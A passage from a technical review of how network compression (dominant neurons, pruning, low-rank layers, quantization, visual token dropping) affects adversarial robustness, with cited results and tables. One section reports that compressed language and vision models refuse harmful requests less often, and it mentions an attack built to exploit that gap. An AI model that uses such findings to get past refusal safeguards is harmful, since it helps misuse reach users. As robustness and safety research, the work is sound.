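- In neuron compressibility, the list gives the total absolute weight coming into each neuron, and a few neurons dominate.
- In spectral compressibility, the list gives the weight matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. A few directions dominate.

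Two small matrices show why dominance might help an attacker:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $A$ and $B$ each add up to 2, so both have total norm $\sqrt2$. $B$ is more compressible, because deleting the 0.2 changes little. Under $A$, a perturbation of length 0.1 keeps that length in every direction. Under $B$, an attacker can aim it along the first direction, where it grows to 0.14. A picture at the point (0.6, 0.8) shrinks from length 1 to 0.86, so the perturbation rises from 10% of the picture's length to 16%. The effect is larger in wider layers. With 100 directions, putting the whole norm into one makes the greatest stretch ten times as large as spreading the norm equally.

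Dominant neurons have a similar effect when the attack budget limits the change to each input. If an attacker can change both inputs by 0.1, the output of each neuron in $A$ can change by 0.1. A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) has the same total norm, but the output of its one nonzero neuron can change by 0.2.

For a layer of width $h$, Barsbey and colleagues prove that the largest singular value satisfies

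$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F,$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the total norm and $\beta$ is the spread, the fraction by which the $k$th singular value falls short of the first. With $k=1$, the bound is 1 for $A$, which is exact, and 1.75 for $B$, whose largest singular value is 1.4. Multiplying such bounds over all the layers, with a correction for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up, gives a bound $\hat L$ on the Lipschitz constant of everything before the final layer. For a two-class network, an attack of size $\delta$ then raises the average loss by at most $\delta \hat L\|C\|$, where $C$ holds the final layer's weights. In small MNIST networks this bound was about ten times too high, but it had a correlation of 0.95 with the real increase.

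A larger upper bound doesn't by itself make a network vulnerable. Barsbey and colleagues also prove lower bounds for single layers, so the strong directions exist. But a strong direction amplifies everything that lies along it, including evidence for the right class. If two classes differ mainly along the first direction of $B$, the gap between them grows by the same factor of 1.4 and the attacker gains nothing. Only experiments can determine whether a network amplifies attacks more than it amplifies the differences between classes.

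### Compressible networks under attack

In the first experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalised the sum of its singular values while holding the total norm fixed. Stronger penalties let them delete more directions without losing clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks lined up with the dominant directions, and their effect on the network's representation grew relative to the image's own contribution, so the evidence for the right class had not grown as much as the attacks' effect.

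In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, attacks on the ordinary version used all twenty leading directions, while attacks on the compressible version concentrated on a few. Projected gradient descent found the strongest direction within six steps. An attack with access only to the network's output scores took about 200 steps to find it.

Several standard image classifiers became less robust in the same way. In a ResNet18, however, a weak penalty on the number of dominant neurons raised robustness slightly, while stronger penalties lowered it. The clearest figures come from two pretrained transformers, a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255.

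| Strength of the penalty | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin Transformer lost 30 percentage points of robust accuracy but less than 2 points of clean accuracy. In tests on clean images alone, the gain in efficiency would have seemed to do little harm, much as the argument for redundancy predicts.

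The harm also carried over to other tasks. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, became more vulnerable on ImageNet after it was fine-tuned with a sparsity penalty on a different set of captioned photographs. A ResNet18 that learned compressible features on CIFAR-100 was still fragile when the researchers froze those features and trained only a new final layer for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks were still less robust.

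Compressibility also made networks easier to fool with universal perturbations. Increasing the total norm of the weights made networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones. This difference makes sense because a dominant direction is a property of the weights, so it is present for every input. Training networks against universal perturbations made the strongest filters more equal.

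The choice is less clear for an engineer who has to prune anyway. Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet18s, one of them with a penalty that made it compressible, and then deleted more and more filters from each. Before pruning, the ordinary network was more robust. Under heavy pruning, it lost most of its accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs, while the compressible network kept considerably more of both. Pruning each layer until it had lost the same fraction of its weight preserved still more accuracy, as did discouraging inequality among the strongest 5% of filters.

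These experiments isolate dominance by fixing the total norm or using a penalty that doesn't depend on it. Common penalties also shrink the weights, which makes a network less sensitive. When Barsbey and colleagues used an ordinary version of the neuron penalty on a ResNet18, robustness rose a little before it fell. The experiments therefore show that strong dominance harms robustness, but mild pressure towards efficiency may not.

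### Deleting individual weights

An earlier paper had found that sparsity could help. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, who are not the group that recorded from monkeys, repeatedly deleted the smallest third of a network's remaining weights and retrained it. They first analysed a linear classifier with weights $w$ and class averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. Its average distance from the boundary is proportional to

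$$\frac{w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\|w\|_2},$$

while a bound on its accuracy under per-pixel attacks has the sum of absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, in the denominator. Deleting many small weights can reduce that sum by more than it reduces the evidence on top. Sparsity should therefore help against per-pixel attacks but not Euclidean ones, for the same reason that the faint cues of Tsipras and colleagues were a liability only under the first kind. Tests on MNIST agreed.

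Removing weights from deep networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 made them more robust to both kinds of attack, up to a point. Removing more made robustness drop steeply, sometimes before clean accuracy did. In one small network, removing 99% of the weights reduced the average input change needed for a successful attack from 2.72 to 1.74.

The gains are less certain than the losses, because Guo and colleagues used attacks that are weak by current standards, some with only one or two steps. Their theorem for deep networks adds little support. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network whose weights are deleted at random. The bound falls only because the deletions might zero out the whole last hidden layer, which would make the network perfectly smooth by making it give every picture the same answer.

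Later researchers pruned networks that were already robust. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave each weight of an adversarially trained network an importance score, initially proportional to the weight. They adjusted the scores by gradient descent to minimise the loss on attacked images, deleted the weights with the lowest scores, and retrained the rest. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Before pruning, clean accuracy was 82.7% and robust accuracy was 51.9%.

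| Weights deleted | HYDRA | Deleting the smallest weights | Sparse network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

A network can evidently keep most of its robustness with a tenth of its weights. The last column suggests that much of the surplus is useful mainly during training, since a network that starts out sparse doesn't find the solution that a pruned one can represent. The majority-vote argument gives a different reason for excess capacity. Still, pruning reduced robustness somewhat more than clean accuracy. With 99% of the weights removed, HYDRA's network kept 89% of its clean accuracy and 80% of its robust accuracy.

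Deleting weights can even create robustness. Sehwag and colleagues took a normally trained VGG16 that had 0% accuracy under attack and deleted half its weights without changing the others, which raised that accuracy to 43.5%. They used adversarial images to choose which weights to delete, so this was a form of adversarial training, but it shows that a fragile network can already contain a fairly robust one, along with weights that undermine it.

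Some published robustness figures for pruned networks are too high. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) retested ten methods for deleting individual weights and four for deleting whole filters. Robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower under AutoAttack where the original papers had used weaker attacks. A simple rule that deletes small weights, in proportions that vary by layer, beat five of the ten more elaborate methods on a ResNet18 with 99% of its weights removed.

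One of the best pruning methods, HARP, comes close to illustrating the third premise. After it removed 99% of the weights from a ResNet18, clean accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.1%, while robust accuracy fell from 49.5% to 45.5%. The removed weights seem to have slightly hurt accuracy on clean images while adding four points under attack, though some of this may reflect a shift in how training balances the two kinds of accuracy. On SVHN, the same method removed 95% of the weights and robust accuracy rose by about four points. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 pruned with HARP scored 23.4% under attack with a tenth of its weights and 12.6% with a hundredth, so it seems that fewer weights can be spared on harder tasks.

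The gains may arise because smaller networks memorise less. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones, and that a suitable amount of sparsity narrows this gap.

Most of these results concern individual weights instead of whole neurons, so they conflict less with those of Barsbey and colleagues than they appear to. A neuron with fewer incoming connections has fewer inputs that a per-pixel attacker can change, so the bound for per-pixel attacks is lower. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on individual weights partly offset the harm from dominant neurons, but not from dominant directions. They also found that HARP and a second pruning method kept the layers' sensitivity to per-pixel changes low, although neither is designed to. Removing filters is riskier. In the HYDRA experiments,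 removing half of them lowered VGG16's robust accuracy by 13 points, even with the learned scores.

### Low rank without dominance

A low-rank layer saves parameters by writing its weight matrix as a product of thinner matrices, so it responds to only a few directions in its input. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) distinguishes the number of directions a layer keeps from how unequally it scales them. In one layer of a VGG16, low-rank training raised the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value from 1.97 to 3.38. Under a single-step attack of Euclidean length 0.3, the full network had 55.0% accuracy and the low-rank network had 43.4%.

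They then added a penalty on the core matrix $S$ of each layer, a small square matrix of size $r$ that has the layer's singular values:

$$\mathcal R(S)=\left\|S^\top S-\alpha^2 I\right\|,\qquad \alpha^2=\frac{\|S\|^2}{r}.$$

This is zero when all the singular values are equal. It is 0 for the matrix $A$ above and about 1.36 for $B$. With about 95% of the parameters removed, the penalty raised accuracy under an attack of length 0.1 from 72.4% to 78.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The attack is too weak to establish how robust these networks are, but the comparison suggests that a layer with few parameters can avoid much of the harm if it stretches inputs equally along its remaining directions. A low-rank layer is also unaffected by changes along the directions it has dropped, which may be an advantage if those directions carried only fragile detail.

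### Quiet neurons and narrow channels

Reducing how many neurons are active on each image can make a network more efficient without making it smaller. Guo and colleagues did this with a small MNIST network by penalising its activations.

| Silent neurons before the last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% |
| 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% |
| 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% |

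Clean accuracy gives almost no sign of where the benefit ends.

Sparse coding keeps neurons inactive through lateral competition, in which each active neuron suppresses others with overlapping features. This removes the kind of interference that affected the five features in two dimensions, and a weak perturbation may not activate a suppressed neuron. But separating overlapping features also magnifies small differences between them. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both are active. Only the second feature contributes to the input's second coordinate, so its value must be that coordinate divided by 0.8. Changing the coordinate by 0.1 then changes the feature by 0.125. If the two directions had an inner product of 0.95, the feature would change by 0.32. Competition can therefore protect inactive neurons while making active ones more sensitive, and low activity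 alone isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

Information-bottleneck training economises on bits. It looks for a representation $Z$ that carries little information about the input $X$ but still predicts the label $Y$, by minimising

$$I(X;Z)-\lambda I(Z;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For the classifier with a hundred agreeing cues, a representation that copies the sign of one cue carries one bit about the input and one about the label. The majority vote of all hundred carries exactly the same. The objective cannot prefer either, although the majority vote can be much harder to fool. This pressure can make a network drop irrelevant detail, as *One Bit Matters* recommends, but it has no tendency to remove cues that agree.

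### Large learning rates

The same training choice can sometimes make a network both more robust and easier to compress. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in gradient descent. Each picture in one of their datasets has two handwritten digits. The left digit determines the label, and a brighter digit on the right agrees with that label in 97.5% of the training pictures. Networks trained with large steps relied more on the left digit and did better on test pictures where the right digit disagreed with the label. They also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons.

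The proposed explanation is that, with large steps, the network makes confident mistakes on the few pictures in which the digits disagree. These mistakes push it strongly towards the better cue, which works against gradient starvation.

The benefit applies to a shift in the data. In the experiments on compressibility and attack, however, larger learning rates at first made networks more robust to per-pixel changes, but the gain disappeared once a few neurons began to dominate. Raising the learning rate can thus lead a network to better cues, but raising it further can concentrate the network's weights in a way that an attacker can use.

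### Compressed language and vision models

People who run large models on modest hardware mostly rely on quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. When HYDRA's pruned networks, which are small image classifiers, were stored with 8 bits per weight, their clean and robust accuracy each fell by less than half a percentage point.

After compressing a language model, researchers usually test whether it still refuses harmful requests. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared a 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with compressed versions. With 4-bit weights, the model complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%, and 19.0% of openly harmful ones, up from 14.7%. The 4-bit version followed explicit instructions almost as well as the 16-bit one. With 8-bit weights, the changes were small and went in both directions. Each test had 300 prompts,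 so only the increase for deceptive requests is clearly larger than chance could produce. A smaller model with 4-bit weights complied with 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%, but 42% of its answers had become repetitive and incoherent. Agnihotri and colleagues also designed an attack to exploit the gap between the two versions of Qwen3-4B, but it widened the gap only modestly.

Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In a related study of social bias, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. One would expect this if compression acts like a small random disturbance, which mostly affects inputs near a decision boundary.

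The compression method also matters. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* that pruning mostly preserved the layout of a model's internal mechanisms but rotated and weakened its features, and that genuine refusals dropped sharply. Quantization changed the mechanisms more but left the surviving features closer to the originals.

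Vision-language models can also save computation by discarding some of the tokens, or small patches, into which they divide a picture. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) reports that this widened the gap between accuracy on clean and perturbed pictures, and that the gap grew as fewer tokens remained. The paper attributes the harm mainly to the step that ranks tokens by importance. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Removing the tokens least related to the text raised one model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 20.4% to 33.7%, while removing those most related to the text made the model less safe.

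The two papers test different things. A small perturbation can change which tokens the ranking keeps, whereas a harmful request may work because the picture contains material that the model's safety training never covered. Discarding part of the input can remove such material, but it can also leave an attacker with less evidence to overcome. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) found that compressing the picture file itself also makes attacks more damaging and brings pictures closer to the decision boundary.

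### Which economies do harm

Sorting the results by what each economy saves removes much of the apparent disagreement.

| Economy | What it saves | Robustness tested | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few dominant neurons or directions (Barsbey and colleagues) | Neurons or parameters, once pruned | Attacks | Decrease, sometimes after a slight increase |
| Low-rank layers (Schotthöfer and colleagues) | Parameters | Single-step attacks | Decrease, unless singular values stay nearly equal |
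| Pruning ordinary networks (Guo and colleagues) | Parameters | Older attacks | Increase, then decrease |
| Pruning with adversarial training (Piras and colleagues) | Parameters | AutoAttack | Usually a decrease, small for the best methods |
| Silent neurons (Guo and colleagues) | Activity | Single-step attacks | Increase, then decrease |
| 8-bit weights (Sehwag and colleagues) | Bits | Projected gradient descent | Almost none |
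| 4-bit weights (Agnihotri and colleagues) | Bits | Refusal of harmful requests | Decrease |
| Fewer picture tokens (*Less Is More -- Until It Breaks*) | Computation | Perturbed pictures | Decrease |
| Fewer picture tokens (Gu and colleagues) | Computation | Refusal of harmful requests | Increase, if the right tokens go |
| Large learning rates (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues) | Neurons, once pruned | Spurious correlations | Increase |

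Strong penalties that concentrate a network in a few neurons or directions have the best-documented harm to robustness among the pressures in everyday training. Extreme pruning is also harmful, but moderate pruning of individual weights isn't necessarily. Nobody has shown that weight decay, the most common pressure, lowers robust accuracy, although Stevinson and colleagues found that it can crowd class directions together.

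The evidence on distillation is indirect. One method in the benchmark, PwoA, prunes a robust network while training it to imitate the original, without using adversarial images. Starting from the same ResNet18 as HARP and deleting 99% of the weights, PwoA lost 5 points of clean accuracy and more than 20 points of robust accuracy. HARP, which uses adversarial images, lost 4 points of robust accuracy. The methods also choose which weights to delete differently, so imitation may not explain the whole gap. But training a student to match its teacher only on clean images does little to make it behave like the teacher under attack.

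Small models are at a disadvantage when they have to learn robustness from scratch, as the sparse networks did. Width also reduces the harm from later pruning. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points in a very wide network and by 1.4 points in a narrower one of the same depth. With a fixed amount of computation, however, a smaller network can be more robust than a larger one, as it was when Bartoldson and colleagues used the saved computation to train on more images.
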